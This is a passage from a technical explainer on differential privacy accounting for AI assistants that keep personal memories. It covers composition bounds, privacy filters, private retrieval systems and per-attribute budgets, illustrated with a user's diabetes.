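| Exact formula from Kairouz and colleagues | 24 | About 2,000 | No |

Simple addition is the best of the three filters for a few releases with large epsilons. The filter from Whitehouse and colleagues is much better for many releases with small epsilons, which is the more likely pattern for an assistant in daily use.

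Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the gap between that filter and the exact formula can't always be closed by calculating the exact total for the releases made so far and halting when it reaches the cap. Suppose an observer sees the first reply and then chooses between two possible second questions. Each pair of releases may fit under the cap on its own. But an observer who chooses one question after some first replies and the other after the rest can learn more than either fixed pair would reveal.

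For releases that meet a common symmetry condition, Regehr and colleagues proved that the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also proposed a type of filter that avoids this excess. After each release, it sets the remaining budget so that this budget and the release's privacy loss, combined exactly, never exceed the previous budget. One version measures the budget by how hard it is to tell two overlapping bell curves apart. It admits about 50% more small pure releases than the earlier filter that used this measure. When the releases are small enough relative to the budget, it admits on average nearly as many as if the designer had fixed every epsilon in advance.

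### A running total without a cap

An odometer suits a provider that wants to monitor the loss but hasn't set a limit. All its readings must be valid at the same time, so it needs a wider margin than a formula for one date chosen in advance. Rogers and colleagues proved that this extra margin is unavoidable in some cases, although it is small. They built an odometer whose readings exceed the advanced formula's bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\ln \ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the data set.

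Whitehouse and colleagues constructed three tighter odometers that don't depend on the size of the data set. One is tightest near a total that the designer picks beforehand, while the other two give up some precision there to stay reasonably tight over a wider range. One of these two, the "mixture" odometer, shows the following reading when every release has a pure epsilon:

$$\frac{V}{2} + \sqrt{2(V+\gamma)\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{V+\gamma}{\gamma}}\right)}, \qquad V = \sum_{i} \varepsilon_i^2.$$

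The designer chooses the positive constant $\gamma$ in advance. With $\gamma = 1$ and a delta of one in a million, the odometer reads 33.4 after a year of menus at 0.1, compared with 31.6 from the advanced formula. The reading is slightly higher, but it is valid on every day of the year. An odometer doesn't prevent any loss, because the application already has the menus by the time the reading looks too high.

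### What each reply must already guarantee

These composition theorems all require a finite bound on the privacy loss from each release. If even one release has no such bound, the total has none either. Language models pick their words at random, but randomness alone doesn't guarantee a bound. Someone has to prove separately how much the protected notes can change the probability of each possible reply.

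The privacy bound on each reply must also hold given the earlier replies. Suppose the assistant stores one of Marta's blood sugar readings. It sends the application the reading plus a random error, and later sends double the reading plus the same error. Each number could satisfy a privacy bound on its own, but subtracting the first from the second gives the exact reading. The assistant would have to draw a new error each time for the losses to add up as the theorems describe.

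A system that uses a filter or an odometer may base the next epsilon on earlier replies, but not directly on the protected notes. If it stopped personalising menus sooner for people with diabetes, the date it stopped would reveal the diagnosis.

If individual releases have their own deltas, these also add up. With a delta of one in a million for each of 1,825 menus, the sum is about one in 550, before the additional delta that advanced composition requires. The odometers from Whitehouse and colleagues require that the probability of each release's privacy loss exceeding its epsilon be at most its delta. This is a slightly stronger guarantee than the usual definition provides, and converting from the usual definition doubles the epsilon. For releases with a delta of zero, the two guarantees are the same.

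Finally, every bound must refer to the same protected unit. Suppose one reply has an epsilon of 0.1 for the clinic note and another has an epsilon of 0.1 for the dinner note. They don't add up to 0.2 for Marta's diabetes, because both notes contain information about it and neither bound covers a change to both at once. Bounds for single notes must be converted into bounds for the whole group, a step known as group privacy, before a filter can count them against a budget for the diagnosis.

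## Why does a guarantee for each answer not cover a long relationship?

Several research groups have built systems that answer questions from a private collection of documents, such as a hospital's records, and protect it with differential privacy. An assistant that looks up its notes on Marta answers questions in much the same way. But the groups usually report an epsilon for a single answer, and Marta's assistant will give her thousands of answers.

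*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five such systems. It argues that a reported epsilon of 10 means little until the reader knows how the two collections being compared may differ, how many answers the 10 covers, and what counts as output. Two systems can differ on all three and still report the same epsilon.

### How one private answer is made

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DPSparseVoteRAG, the best-known of the five systems. In a typical setting, the software finds the 50 documents most relevant to a question and randomly assigns one to each of 50 copies of a language model. Each copy then votes for the next word of the answer. Changing one document can change only one vote, so adding a little noise to the count is enough to hide the change.

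In a simpler version of the system, every word uses some of the privacy budget. When Koga and colleagues asked it what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it ran out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a". DPSparseVoteRAG avoids most of this use. Before each word, it checks, again with noise, whether enough copies choose the same word that the model would write without any documents. If they do, it prints that word. It uses some of the budget on a noisy vote only when the documents seem to affect the next word.

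In one experiment with an epsilon of 10 per answer, the best setting used 2 for each privately chosen word, which allows five such words if the epsilons are simply added. A small model answered 57% of trivia questions correctly with this setting, compared with 49% for the simpler version. Across Koga and colleagues' experiments, the system beat a model with no documents mostly at an epsilon of 10 or more.

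Three of the five systems in the survey use an epsilon of about 10 as their main setting. Zhang found no argument in the papers that this is safe enough for real use, and concludes that it reflects the point at which the methods become useful. With an epsilon of 10, an observer's odds can rise by a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 99.6%.

### A hundred answers

Koga and colleagues prove their guarantee "for any question", meaning any single question. For many questions, the composition theorems bound the total privacy loss, and at these budgets that bound is only slightly below the sum of the individual losses. Zhang calculated the best possible bound for 100 answers, each with a pure epsilon guarantee, allowing a total delta of one in a million. The last column below comes from the worst-case release described earlier, a biased coin toss between two outputs.

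| Epsilon per answer | Simple addition | Best possible bound | Chance that all 100 tosses point to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83.5 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 2 | 200 | 199.6 | 3 in a million |
| 5 | 500 | Just under 500 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,000 | Just under 1,000 | 99.5% |

The discount depends on answers cancelling each other out. With an epsilon of 5, the coin lands on the revealing side 99.3% of the time, so little cancels. Even with an epsilon of 2, a run of 100 revealing answers is more likely than the one in a million that delta allows, so the bound has to cover almost all of that run's privacy loss.

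Koga and colleagues also allow a delta of one in 10,000 per answer. If Marta's assistant sent five menus a day with this guarantee, epsilon would total 18,250 and delta 0.18 after a year. After five and a half years, delta would reach 1, and any disclosure would satisfy the definition.

These are upper limits, and the real loss may be much smaller. DPSparseVoteRAG doesn't match the worst case that these limits assume, and an analysis of its individual votes might give a lower total. But according to Zhang, none of the papers that report an epsilon per answer states any bound for a series of answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, also lists privacy accounting over a whole session as an open problem.

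Answering each question from a random sample of the documents would lower the cost, but not by much. With an epsilon of 10, using a random 1% of the collection each time reduces the loss per answer to

$$\ln\!\left(1 + 0.01\,(e^{10} - 1)\right) \approx 5.4.$$

The total privacy loss still grows in proportion to the number of answers, and the sample will usually miss the one document needed to answer the question. In a test that Zhang cites, this approach did worse than using no documents at all. Other designs avoid the growth by capping how often each document may contribute, or by replacing the collection with a protected synthetic copy.

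Attacks on these systems have recovered far less than the bounds permit. Koga and colleagues tried to tell from the answers whether a particular doctor-patient conversation was in the collection. At an epsilon of 10, their attack did no better than guessing. This is reassuring about that attack on that collection, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it. Zhang scores such attacks by how often they rank a document from the collection above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. An epsilon of 10 allows a score of 0.99995, and even an epsilon of 1 allows 0.73. Koga and colleagues also asked only one question about each conversation.

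In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) repeated each attempt to extract text ten times and counted a leak if any attempt succeeded. Without protection, they extracted 358 items from a collection of web pages. With DPSparseVoteRAG, they extracted none at an epsilon of 1 per answer, 33 at 5, 79 at 10 and 203 at 20. A collection of company emails leaked less, with no items extracted at an epsilon of up to 10 and nine at 20, compared with 217 without protection.

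The counts don't show how much the repetition added, and Yao and colleagues were promoting a rival method without a formal guarantee. Still, an operator would have been wrong to read "epsilon 10" as a promise about the whole service, because it covered only one attempt, and simple addition gives an epsilon of 100 for ten.

### Twenty records about one person

All five systems protect individual documents. That is equivalent to protecting individual people only if each person has one document, an assumption Koga and colleagues state explicitly. They say the privacy definition extends easily to people with several records, though this may make the system less useful.

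The generic way to extend it is group privacy. Suppose a patient has $m$ records. Remove them one at a time, which gives a chain of collections $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_m$, where each differs from the next by one record. With a pure epsilon for single records, the definition applies at every link:

$$\Pr[D_0] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[D_1] \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[D_2] \le \dots \le e^{m\varepsilon}\Pr[D_m],$$

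where $\Pr[D_i]$ is short for the probability that the output from $D_i$ falls in some set $S$. The person's epsilon is at most $m\varepsilon$. If each record has an epsilon of 10, a patient with 20 records has a bound of only 200, and that is for one answer.

Delta grows faster, because each link multiplies the deltas from the links after it by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The total is

$$\delta\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(m-1)\varepsilon}).$$

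At an epsilon of 10 and a delta of one in 10,000 for each record, the generic rule gives a delta of 2.2 for a person with two records. A probability can't exceed 1, so this rule gives that person no guarantee. An analysis of a particular system could give a better figure, but someone would have to do it and would need to know how many records each person has. Koga and colleagues treat every conversation in their medical test data as a separate document, and Zhang notes that the evaluations don't include the number of conversations per patient.

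Even systems that protect one document can define that protection differently. Some compare a collection with and without one document, while DPSparseVoteRAG compares two collections of equal size that differ in one person's document. Swapping a document amounts to removing one and adding another, so converting a guarantee of the first kind into the second can double the epsilon.

Nearly every entry in a personal memory concerns the same person, whereas a patient with 20 records in a hospital archive is one person among thousands. The 65 ChatGPT users with entries in the donated files averaged about 32 each, so an epsilon of 10 per entry would add up to an average bound of about 315 per user for a single reply.

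Voting also works badly in a memory like this because it passes on what many documents agree about and hides what only one contains. If each document comes from a different patient, what they share is medical knowledge, such as which drug treats a fever, but Marta's notes are all about her, so what they share is that she has diabetes. If 40 of her notes point to low-sugar food, most of the copies will vote for it and the noise won't change the result. A fact she mentioned once, such as an allergy to penicillin, gets one vote and loses, and much of what makes a personal memory useful is written down only once. Koga and colleagues left out trivia questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because the method would probably fail on them.

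Protecting Marta's whole history as a single unit would solve the counting problem, but it would keep the assistant from adapting much to her. Its replies would have to be nearly as likely with someone else's memory, or an empty one, as with hers. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that removing a personal agent's only user removes everything the agent was meant to adapt to.

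The alternative is a unit between a note and a person, such as one fact, one episode or one week. With a guarantee per note, the privacy loss for a fact that appears in $k$ notes can reach $k\varepsilon$ under the generic rule. Marta's diabetes appears in two notes by April, the clinic note and the dinner note, and the number will rise as she keeps asking about food. The guarantee therefore gets weaker for the facts that matter most to her, even if the assistant never changes its settings. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using all the notes about one attribute as the unit.

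The choice of unit also determines which losses add up. If one reply uses only Marta's January notes and another uses only her February notes, changing a single note can affect only one of the replies, so the two losses don't add for that note. But if both months' notes contain evidence of her diabetes, the losses do add for that fact. Lin and colleagues find the same problem in methods that save privacy budget by splitting private data into separate batches. These methods save budget only if the protected fact stays within one batch, and giving every record a different identification number doesn't ensure that.

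### When the assistant shows its sources

Many systems that answer from documents also display the passages they used, so that readers can check the answer. This cancels the guarantee, however small the epsilon. Let $D$ be the collection, $z$ one of its documents, and $D'$ the collection without $z$. A system that doesn't have $z$ can't display it, so the probability of seeing $z$ under $D'$ is zero. The definition then requires

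$$\Pr[\text{display } z \mid D] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta = \delta.$$

If the system always displays the documents it retrieved, the left side is 1 for each of them, so delta must also be 1. Choosing the documents at random doesn't help, because each one may appear with a probability of at most delta. With a delta of one in 10,000, a system could show a given source at most about once in 10,000 answers.

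This matters only when the guarantee should protect against the person looking at the sources. Marta loses no privacy by reading her own notes. But the design application may learn from ChatGPT that a user has a dog-walking business. An epsilon for the wording of ChatGPT's replies would not cover that disclosure, because the application can receive the remembered fact itself.

An assistant that acts for its user produces more than replies. Lahjouji and Colaco list its queries, the information it passes to outside tools and its messages to other agents, and each may reach a different observer. Suppose Marta asks for a restaurant near her hotel. Her assistant might search the web for "low-sugar menu" and then reply with a randomised list of places. A guarantee for the reply doesn't cover the query, which the search company sees. Timing can also count as output, for example if replies take longer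 when the assistant consults its notes on health.

### Why fresh noise averages out

Suppose an assistant adds a new random error to the same number each time it answers. An observer who sees several answers can average them to estimate the true number. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this averaging works and proposes a remedy called RootGuard.

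In their setting, an assistant holds a patient's medical measurements and sends noisy versions to an outside service, which calculates a risk score. The service may also be trying to recover the true values. Anshumaan and colleagues divide the range of each measurement into 1,000 points and use a form of differential privacy in which the limit depends on distance:

$$\Pr[\text{output in } S \mid x] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')} \, \Pr[\text{output in } S \mid x'],$$

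where $d(x,x')$ is the number of steps between two possible true values. An epsilon of 0.1 makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart but allows a factor of $e^{10}$ between values 100 steps apart. It is therefore much weaker than an ordinary epsilon of 0.1, and the two numbers shouldn't be compared. At this setting the noise typically moves a value by about 20 steps, or 2% of the range.

They tested eight clinical formulas, each on 200 men from a US health survey. The observer requested the same measurement 1 to 16 times, received it once more for the risk score, and calculated its most likely true value. The table gives the observer's average error as a percentage of the average true value, so a lower figure means less privacy.

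| Extra requests | New noise each time | Noise added once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a fall from 21.8% to 6.2%, but its detailed results and conclusion give the figures above. Those figures fit the usual rule that averaging $n$ noisy readings divides the error by about $\sqrt{n}$. Sixteen requests plus the final one make 17 readings, and 22.4% divided by $\sqrt{17}$ is 5.4%.

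This can happen without an attacker. If Marta's assistant sends her blood sugar reading to a diagnostic service, a pharmacy and an insurer, adding new noise each time, the three together can estimate it more accurately than any one of them alone.

A value calculated from private values can also reveal them. Suppose the assistant sends a fitness application Marta's height, weight and body mass index (BMI), each with its own noise. BMI is weight divided by height squared, so the application can divide the noisy weight by the noisy BMI and take the square root. This gives it a second estimate of her height, although the assistant sent her height only once.

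Some formulas make the leak far worse. Suppose the assistant releases a measurement $x$ between 1 and 100, and also releases $1/x$. When $x$ goes from 1 to 2, it moves by about 1% of its range, but $1/x$ falls from 1 to 0.5, about half of its range. Noise meant to blur a 1% change in $1/x$ is too small to hide that drop. Anshumaan and colleagues proved that the privacy loss for the original measurement can increase by a factor equal to the formula's steepest slope, after adjusting for the two ranges. For $1/x$ the factor is about 100, so a nominal epsilon of 0.1 per step can become 10.

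RootGuard adds noise to each original measurement once, stores the results and calculates everything else from them. An application that receives a noisy height and a noisy weight could therefore calculate the BMI it receives by itself. Repeated requests return the same stored number, so services that compare what they received find identical copies. All of this is post-processing, so later requests add no privacy loss.

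Unlike the assistant in the earlier blood sugar example, RootGuard never reuses the true reading. It would double the noisy reading, so subtracting one number from the other would only produce the same noisy reading.

The privacy argument relies on post-processing, not on the paper's main theorem. As printed, the theorem is too loose to be useful, because its upper bound on the observer's advantage is a sum in which every numerical measurement adds at least 1, and the advantage can't exceed 1 anyway.

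RootGuard can also make the risk scores more accurate, because the assistant doesn't have to reserve part of a fixed budget for repeated requests. In one comparison with equal total budgets, the average error in the scores was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% with new noise each time. Part of the gain comes from putting less noise on the measurements that affect the score most. In the repeated-request test, this let the observer estimate the least noisy measurement more accurately, to within 15.1%, compared with 22.4% when all measurements had the same epsilon. The accuracy results held up when GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, ran the assistant's side of 21,600 sessions.

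For an assistant like Marta's, the main limitation is that RootGuard works on numbers. The assistant can replace a blood sugar reading of 7.2 with a neighbouring value such as 7.1 or 7.3, but "Busy at a clinic on Tuesday mornings" has no obvious neighbours. RootGuard can also encrypt items such as names, whose exact content the service doesn't need, but Anshumaan and colleagues leave free text to future work. They also assume that the software has already identified every sensitive value correctly. It would probably miss Marta's dinner note, since nothing in it looks like medical data.

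The experiments also cover single sessions in which the measurements stay the same. RootGuard draws its noise at the start of a conversation. Unless the assistant keeps the noisy values from one conversation to the next, an observer could average out the noise over many conversations instead of many requests.

Storing the noisy values works only while the true values don't change. If Marta weighs herself every week, each new weight needs new noise, or the stored value will be out of date. If her weight hardly changes over a year, the average of the 52 noisy values will be close to her actual weight.

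## Can a lifetime budget be enforced on one person's memory?

DP-MemView, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, sets a fixed budget for each sensitive fact about one user and tracks how much of it is used across a series of requests. This limits what all the replies together can reveal to an outside application, such as the meal planner that can't read the user's notes but can repeatedly request menus.

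### How DP-MemView answers a request

A piece of trusted software, the interface, sits between the memory and the language model that writes the replies. Only the interface reads the stored notes, and it never passes them on. It picks a style of answer from a public list and sends that choice to the model with the request. For health questions, one style might be blood-sugar-conscious advice, which guides the model without stating that the user has diabetes. Every list also includes a generic style, which is the same for all users.

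The operator divides the memory into areas, such as food and finance. For each protected attribute, the operator also groups every position in the memory whose contents could help reveal it. These groups can overlap. For example, Marta's note that she prefers inexpensive, low-sugar dinners would belong to both the diabetes group and the debt group.

When a request arrives, the interface goes through four steps for each relevant area:

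1. It looks up which notes the fixed rules assign to this kind of request.
2. It finds every attribute whose group includes at least one of those notes.
3. It checks whether each of these attributes has enough budget left.
4. If they all do, it picks a style at random, favouring styles that fit the notes, and adds the cost to every affected attribute's ledger. If any attribute is short, it releases the generic style and charges nothing.

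In Kim and colleagues' running example, notes 1 to 3 could reveal diabetes, notes 3 to 5 could reveal debt, and an application asks for an affordable dinner. For the food part of the request, the interface would read notes 2 and 3, so it needs enough budget left in both the diabetes and debt ledgers. The balances below are invented, with a cap of 2 for each attribute, and each choice uses 2/3, or about 0.67.

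| Step | Diabetes ledger | Debt ledger | Style released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 2.00 | 0.67 | |
| Food | 2.00 | 0.67 | Generic |
| Finance | 2.00 | 1.33 | Strict budget |

The diabetes ledger is full, so the interface releases the generic food style even though the debt ledger has room. For finance, it reads only notes relevant to debt, picks the strict-budget style and records the privacy loss in the debt ledger. The model then suggests a cheap dinner without taking blood sugar into account.

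### Picking a style at random

To pick a style, the interface uses the exponential mechanism, a standard method for making a private choice from a list. Each style $v$ gets a score $u(v)$ between 0 and 1, and the interface picks it with probability

$$\Pr[v] = \frac{\exp\left(\varepsilon\, u(v) / 2\Delta\right)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\left(\varepsilon\, u(v') / 2\Delta\right)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that any score can change when the notes in one protected group change. Such a change can alter the top of the fraction by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and the bottom by the same factor at most. The probability of any style therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

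In the experiments, 40% of the score depends on how well a style suits the request and 60% on how well it fits the notes, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. Suppose there are two food styles, low-sugar and ordinary, that suit a request equally well. If the notes fully support the low-sugar style, it scores 1 and the ordinary style scores 0.4. At a cost of 0.67, the interface picks the low-sugar style with probability

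$$\frac{e^{0.556}}{e^{0.556} + e^{0.222}} \approx 58\%.$$

The figure is 42% for a user whose notes point the other way, so a user with diabetes would get the wrong style in about two out of five of these choices.

### The theorem and its six conditions

Kim and colleagues proved that the whole transcript satisfies pure differential privacy for each protected attribute, with an epsilon equal to that attribute's cap. The guarantee covers two memories that differ in any number of the notes in that attribute's group. It holds even if the application chooses each request after reading the earlier replies, and whatever background knowledge the application has. With a cap of 2, a 1% suspicion can't rise above 6.9%, however many requests the application sends. If two memories differ in the evidence for both diabetes and debt, the caps add up to 4.

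The theorem requires the interface to meet six conditions:

1. The list of styles is the same whatever the notes contain.
2. The interface charges every attribute whose notes it reads.
3. Each released style either doesn't depend on the protected notes or comes from the exponential mechanism. The notes and the scores stay inside the interface.
4. The order of the steps, the notes to read and the cost of each choice depend only on the requests, the fixed rules and what the interface has already released.
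5. The interface checks the cap before every choice and updates the ledgers after it, without exception.
6. The model that writes the replies, and every other signal the application can see, depends on the notes only through the released styles.

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for basic composition. Only the private choices add to the privacy loss, and the cap limits the sum of their epsilons.

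The fourth condition ensures that running out of budget reveals nothing. The interface adds to the diabetes ledger whenever a request calls for those positions in the memory, whether or not the notes there concern diabetes. Every user has a diabetes ledger, and the same requests fill it at the same rate for everyone.

Lin and colleagues extended the bound to an assistant that also revises its own instructions based on private experience. They showed that a single bound can cover both these revisions and the memory reads, but that it fails if the assistant then uses the raw memory when taking an action.

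### Tests on paired memories

No public data set contains two versions of one person's memory that differ only in whether the person has, say, diabetes, so Kim and colleagues generated 320 such pairs. Each memory has 28 notes, and the two versions differ in four to six of them. The protected attributes are type 2 diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt and recent job loss. The main test used the same 16 requests for both versions, and eight of these were relevant to the protected attribute.

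The researchers trained a classifier, called an auditor, to tell from the replies which version of the memory the assistant had used. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random transcript from a user with the attribute above one from a user without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the replies from 0 to 1 for needed personalisation (how well replies to users with the attribute took it into account) and unneeded personalisation (how much replies to users without the attribute catered to it).

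These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a cap of 2. The online version of DP-MemView allows three choices per attribute at 0.67 each. The planned version receives the number of choices in advance and divides the budget among them.

| What the model receives | AUC | Needed personalisation | Unneeded personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic style only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
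| Raw notes | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| DP-MemView, online | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| DP-MemView, planned | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.175 |

With the online version, the auditor does no better than chance, and needed personalisation is nearly as high as with the raw notes. Because a model with no access to the notes already scores 0.426 on needed personalisation, it is fairer to compare the gains over that score, which are 0.080 for DP-MemView and 0.095 for the raw notes.

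Most of that gain may not come from the notes. DP-MemView also raised unneeded personalisation by 0.075. The two measures use different checklists, so the difference between them isn't exact. But this pattern would be expected from an interface that assigns specific styles almost at random, since nearly as many would go to people who don't need them as to people who do.

The other results fit this explanation. Needed personalisation stayed at about 0.51 when the cap rose from 1 to 4, even though a higher cap makes each choice more accurate. Under the same cap, allowing four choices instead of two raised it from 0.487 to 0.527, although each choice was less accurate. The planned version makes the most choices, with the least budget for each, and has the highest score.

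To some extent this is unavoidable. If an application can't tell from 16 replies whether a user has diabetes, then the replies can't differ much between users who have it and users who don't. But a cap of 2 leaves more room than this system used. By a formula in Zhang's survey, it allows an AUC of up to

$$\frac{e^2}{1+e^2} \approx 0.88,$$

which is higher than the 0.842 for the raw notes. The near-chance result therefore doesn't follow from the guarantee. It reflects how weakly this interface's choices depend on the notes.

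The AUC figures are also imprecise. Every detection rate Kim and colleagues measured on these pairs is a multiple of 1/64, so the auditor's test set probably had only 64 pairs. In a second test, on 80 pairs built from publicly available text, the AUC was 0.562 for the online version and 0.730 for the raw notes.

### What happened without the safeguards

Kim and colleagues also removed three of the safeguards from the online version, one at a time:

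| Change | Actual epsilon | AUC | Needed personalisation | Unneeded personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only one of the affected attributes | 4.0 | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.160 |
| Always pick the highest-scoring style | No finite limit | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |
| Remove the cap | 5.33 | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.161 |

Incomplete charging is the hardest failure to notice. The ledger still showed a total of 2.0 when the true total was 4.0, so an operator who forgot that the dinner note relates to diabetes as well as debt would see nothing wrong.

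Using the notes to always pick the best style raised needed personalisation by 0.171 over the generic style, and unneeded personalisation by only 0.003. A user would want this version, but it also reveals the most.

In another test, the researchers kept the selection private but published the highest internal score. From those scores alone, an auditor reached an AUC of 0.976.

### When the budget runs out

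With a cap of 2 and a privacy loss of 0.67 per choice, each attribute's budget allows three choices. In the 16-request test, eight requests needed the protected notes, so five of them got the generic style. If an application requests five menus a day and every request uses the diabetes notes, the budget runs out after the third menu on the first day, and the other 1,822 menus that year are generic.

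Cheaper choices make the budget last longer but are less accurate. The last column below uses the earlier example with two styles.

| Cost per choice | Choices under a cap of 2 | Time at five a day | Chance of the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | One menu | 73% |
| 0.67 | 3 | Less than a day | 58% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 days | 51.2% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 40 days | 50.1% |
| 0.0011 | 1,825 | 1 year | 50.01% |

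Privacy filters that allow a small delta would permit more of the choices that use the least privacy budget, but those choices are hardly better than chance.

If a user has ten applications, each with its own budget of 2, and they later combine what they received, the total is 20. If they share one budget instead, the first to request three menus uses it up. A pharmacy application would then get only generic styles, even though the user's diabetes is much more relevant to it.

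### Renewing the budget every month

An operator might be tempted to reset the ledgers on the first of each month. The user would then get three personalised menus a month, or 36 a year. But Marta's diabetes doesn't reset. The monthly budgets all protect the same fact, so they add up:

$$12 \times 2 = 24.$$

An epsilon of 24 lets the odds rise by a factor of about 26 billion. After a year, the guarantee is useless, and 98% of the menus are still generic.

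The actual loss can be well below this bound. In the two-style example, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.4, or $e^{1/3}$. That is an epsilon of 1/3, half of what the ledger records. The total loss from 36 choices is therefore an epsilon of at most 12, which could still turn a 1% suspicion into 99.9% if all 36 choices pointed the same way.

A more typical result comes from an application that can recognise the style of each personalised menu and uses the more common style to guess whether the user has diabetes. If it started with no prior information about this, it would be right about 62% of the time after the first three choices. With monthly renewals, its accuracy would rise to about 84% after one year and 98% after four.

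If the privacy budget renewed monthly, the interface could use only 0.167 a month to stay under a yearly cap of 2. Split among three choices, that would allow 0.056 for each, and the choices would be right 50.7% of the time.

Renewing a budget is easier to defend for a temporary fact than for a lifelong condition, where every renewal raises the total. A pregnancy would span about nine monthly budgets of 2 each, for a total of 18, while three months of unemployment would span three, for a total of 6. With quarterly budgets of the same size, the total for the unemployment would be about 2, or 4 if it crossed a renewal date.

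### A budget for each document

Instead of one ledger per attribute, a system can keep one per document. This is called individual accounting. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, used it in a system called MURAG, which answers questions from a large private collection. Each document starts with enough budget for $M$ answers at $\varepsilon_q$ each. MURAG charges a document only when a question calls for it, and retires the document once its budget runs out. Over any number of questions, the epsilon for one document is at most

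$$M \varepsilon_q.$$

For this to work, MURAG considers only documents whose relevance score exceeds a fixed threshold. Whether a document qualifies then depends on its own score and remaining budget, not on other documents. Taking the 50 best matches wouldn't work, because removing one would move another into the top 50, so every document could affect which others the system uses.

In the main experiments, $M$ was 1, so each document could contribute to only one answer. With a total epsilon of 10 for 100 unrelated questions, MURAG beat a model without documents in most cases. Counting every answer against the whole collection's budget required a total epsilon of more than 1,000 to do as well. MURAG could use a smaller epsilon because most documents were relevant to only one or two of the questions.

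MURAG does worse when questions overlap. Zhang calculated how long a document lasts when $M$ is 1. If each question has a 1% chance of calling for the document, it has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions. At 25%, it has a less than even chance of lasting three. Wu and colleagues also tested 400 questions in linked groups, and only 17.6% of the documents MURAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. A variant that uses noisy counts to set a new threshold for each question raised this to 40.7%.

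A personal memory is close to the worst case for MURAG. Nearly every menu request would need Marta's dinner note, so MURAG would retire the note after the first menu. Raising $M$ to 5 would keep the note for one day but multiply epsilon by five.

The per-document cap also does not limit what the menus reveal about her diabetes, because after one low-sugar note is retired, others can still influence the menus under their own budgets. With 40 such notes at an epsilon of 10 each, the generic bound for the diagnosis is an epsilon of 400.

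Another difference is that MURAG has to keep its balances secret, because they depend on which documents matched the questions. DP-MemView's balances depend only on the requests and the fixed rules, so showing them to an application reveals nothing about the notes.

### Budgets in other units

Some systems keep a running total of disclosures without using differential privacy. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a cloud model plan tasks on a user's computer without seeing the files. The software sends the model only coarse labels, and each label adds points to the file's total. A file's general type adds 0.5 points, its more specific role adds 2, and a link to another file adds 3. Once the total reaches the file's cap, the software withholds further labels.

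The cap is necessary because labels that are harmless alone can identify a file in combination. An attacker who saw all of a file's labels, with no cap, picked the right file out of 15 candidates 94.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% from its type alone. But the designers set each label's point value by judgement, so two points used on the label "medical record" could reveal more about Marta than ten used on her spreadsheets. Yu and colleagues don't present the total as a full information-theoretic guarantee.

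PlanTwin works better than DP-MemView over long use. Over a run of 58 tasks, the cloud model used up the available budgets in all ten types of work, but the average quality of its plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. One reason is that PlanTwin counts a label against the budget only once, so the cloud model can keep using what it has already seen. Quality fell more, from 0.753 to 0.520, in coding tasks, which returned to the same files.

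*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits privacy loss per answer rather than over a lifetime. A small model on the user's device reads a private document and works with a larger cloud model that can't see it. The software measures how far the document shifts the choice of each word, counts that shift against the answer's budget, and stops using the document when the budget runs out. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, a budget of 16 or less per answer left accuracy close to that of the cloud model alone. Without a limit, answers used 52 to 72 on average.

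These budgets also add up across answers, so five answers a day at 16 each would total 29,200 in a year. The unit isn't interchangeable with epsilon, but a total that large would no longer be a useful limit.

### Spending the budget once

A system can use its whole privacy budget at the start and then reuse the result without using any more. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with DP-SynRAG, which replaces a private collection of documents with an artificial one. DP-SynRAG groups the documents by common keywords, using noisy counts. A language model then writes a new text for each group, one word at a time, with a limit on how much any document can affect the choice of word.

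All later answers come from the artificial collection, which makes them post-processing, so the total epsilon stays at 10 for any number of questions. In a test on medical records covering 100 diseases, all invented, a small model using DP-SynRAG named the right disease in 67% of cases, compared with 87% when it used the original records and 0% when it had no records. In a comparison using another small model, a method that adds noise to each answer failed completely at 20 questions, even with a total epsilon of 20.

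DP-SynRAG keeps what many documents have in common. Its accuracy was 79% for diseases mentioned in more than 150 records, but below 1% for those mentioned in 30 or fewer. The ChatGPT users with entries in the donated files had about 32 each, across all subjects. An artificial copy of a record that small would probably lose almost everything useful.

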